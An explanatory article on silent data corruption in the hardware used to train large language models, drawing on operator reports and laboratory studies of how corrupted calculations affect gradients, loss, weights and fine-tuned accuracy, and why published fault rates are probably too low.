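Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days:

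| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU's main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| All other causes | 72 | 17.2% |

The report gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which doesn't match its count of 148. Its 58.7% total for all GPU problems contains the same error and should be 64%.

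The Llama 3 table lists six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days, or one every nine days, which agrees with Google's estimate in *Gemini* (2023) that silent corruption would affect training every week or two. But the table counts only interruptions, so it leaves out any corruption that nobody noticed. Meta also classes silent corruption as a suspected rather than confirmed hardware problem.

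According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's training system immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums from each device to locate any hardware fault. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, so about one in 6,700 steps had confirmed corruption. The true rate may be higher, because the system did not repeat steps that looked normal.

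Google's newer Ironwood chip checks for faults even when no metrics look suspicious. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, describe a circuit that picks operations at random and repeats them on a neighbouring part of the chip when that part is idle. They report that it has consistently found defective units that every other test missed, but they don't say how many.

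Figures from ByteDance are harder to interpret. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) uses the term "implicit failures" for problems without a clear signal, such as stalled jobs, slowdowns and silent corruption. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites ByteDance's count of 5,948 implicit and 38,236 explicit failures in three months. It attributes these failures to a system of 9,600 GPUs, but ByteDance counted them across all its language-model training jobs. The 5,948 also include stalls and slowdowns, so they do not give a rate of silent corruption.

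### What corrupted results did to gradients, loss and weights

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. The software ran every calculation in a set order, so two healthy machines gave identical results and any difference came from the fault.

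To isolate the effect on a single training step, they copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step. They measured the worst error in the gradient as

max over steps of ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

where g is the correct gradient, g′ the faulty machine's gradient, and ‖·‖ the square root of the sum of squares. The largest value on any machine was 5.1%, so even the worst gradient pointed almost exactly in the right direction.

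When the team stopped copying the weights and trained models from scratch, each faulty machine's loss stayed nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but its weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights also began to drift quickly. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most machines, although some made errors millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss then drives the paths apart.

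Different weights need not make a worse model. In fine-tuning tests on multiple-choice questions, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than those of a model trained on the same data in another order. On one set of questions, though, the outcome was very different for one machine:

| Machine | Wrong values in attention outputs | Worst gradient error | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
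|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | None | 90.79% |
| Node 6 | 1.7 per billion | 0.4% | 0% |
| Node 10 | 4.8 per thousand | 1.0% | 89.97% |
| Node 11 | 29 per thousand | 5.1% | 90.61% |

Node 6 had one of the lower error rates, yet its model lost all its accuracy. The loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, leaving too little time to recover. Similar jumps on other machines came earlier and did no lasting harm. The error rates come from separate tests, so Node 6 may have made worse errors during fine-tuning than in those tests. Still, a machine's average error rate was clearly a poor guide to the damage it could do.

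The training loss is also an unreliable sign of hardware faults, since Node 10 kept disturbing the gradients without visibly affecting the loss. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), about Meta's use of AMD chips, reports that the rate of training failures has more than halved from its peak as engineers dealt with silent corruption and other faults. It cites a difference of less than 0.3% between the training loss on AMD and Nvidia chips as evidence that the fixes preserve correctness. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that such a close match can't rule out corrupted calculations.

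These experiments exaggerate the effect of a faulty machine in one respect, because each model trained entirely on one. In a large run, gradients from many healthy machines would dilute most errors. The experiments may also understate the effect, because pausing to compare results reduced the load on the chips, and so probably the number of faults. One machine seldom made errors when the team paused to compare results after every block of the network, but made errors at every step when they compared only once per step.

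In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected intermittent faults into models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The faults caused short jumps in the loss, lasting changes to the weights, and invalid numbers that spread through later calculations. Repeating the latest training step after a suspicious update largely prevented the harm.

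Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that the harm from a fault depends heavily on its location while the model is processing text. Faults in the calculations that decide which tokens an attention head focuses on caused lasting deviations. During gradient calculation, the harm depended mostly on the size of the gradients' exponents instead.

### Real faults compared with laboratory faults

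Flipping one random bit per trial is a reasonable model of a particle strike, but a defective chip keeps making errors in the same place. Suppose that one chip in 1,000 is defective and always gets the same 1% of its inputs wrong. Across all the chips, one answer in 100,000 is wrong. If these errors were independent, running every input twice would give two wrong answers only once in 10 billion. But a second run on the same defective chip repeats the mistake, so both answers are wrong once in 100,000. A second run on a different, randomly chosen chip would restore most of the protection.

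Real defects are often less regular than this. Dixit and colleagues stress that their errors were repeatable, but they described a fault they had managed to trace, and repeatable faults are easier to trace. Vavelidou and colleagues tried to reproduce errors on a group of defective servers by running single instructions in a loop for 100 hours. The error recurred on only one server, even though they also tried the inputs that had originally failed. On the others, the error depended on which instructions had run just before. Many of the instruction types that sometimes failed did so at fewer than 1% of the places where they occurred in a program. A short hardware test can therefore miss a defect that causes errors in a long training run.

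Jouppi and colleagues report that changes in voltage and temperature can also trigger intermittent errors, as can particular patterns in the data. Ma and colleagues found that errors on two of the machines they tested peaked in the first few training steps, and they attribute this to the heavier load when training starts. A fault-injection campaign that gives every bit the same chance of flipping at every moment would miss these bursts.

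The errors also look different from single bit flips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a GPU for over three million simulator hours. Some faults turned numbers into zeros, infinities or invalid values. Most errors that flipped bits flipped more than one, and wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals that matched the groups in which a GPU processes data. These faults were simulated, but they suggest that flipping one bit of a finished result poorly imitates a fault in the circuit that computes it.

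Multiplying the laboratory averages in earlier sections by the rate of defective chips, one per thousand, won't predict how often a deployed network fails. Those averages measure the harm from one flipped bit, but a defective chip may produce no errors for weeks and then thousands in an hour.

If a chip fails only on certain values, an attacker who controls the input could in principle choose values that trigger the fault. The attacker would have to get the request to that chip, and would have the same difficulty as Vavelidou and colleagues in reproducing the errors.

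### What the records leave out

Operators decide what to publish, and some count defective processors while others count interrupted jobs or corrupted training steps. Combining these figures into one fault rate requires details such as how many chips a run used and how long each step took. Each new detection method has also found faulty machines that older methods missed, so the published rates are probably too low.

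Fewer records cover inference, the use of a model after training. Ma and colleagues note that most laboratory studies of silent corruption in neural networks concern inference and few concern training. In contrast, all of the operators' AI-specific figures cited above come from training. Dixit and colleagues mention inference among the jobs that Meta's servers run, but give no separate figure for it. Corruption is also harder to notice during inference. A training system can repeat a step and compare the results, but a server that answers each question once has nothing to compare its answer with. To the user, a corrupted answer may look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

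None of these accounts describes a confirmed case of someone deliberately causing a hardware fault in a deployed network, or combining a fault with an adversarial input. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because the operators were looking for broken chips. If an attacker flipped bits in a model's stored weights by disturbing the memory, as researchers have done in the laboratory, the processor would still pass every arithmetic test. To detect the change, an operator would have to check the weights before restarting the program, because restarting would reload them and erase the evidence. Detecting a combined attack would also require a record of the input that caused the failure.
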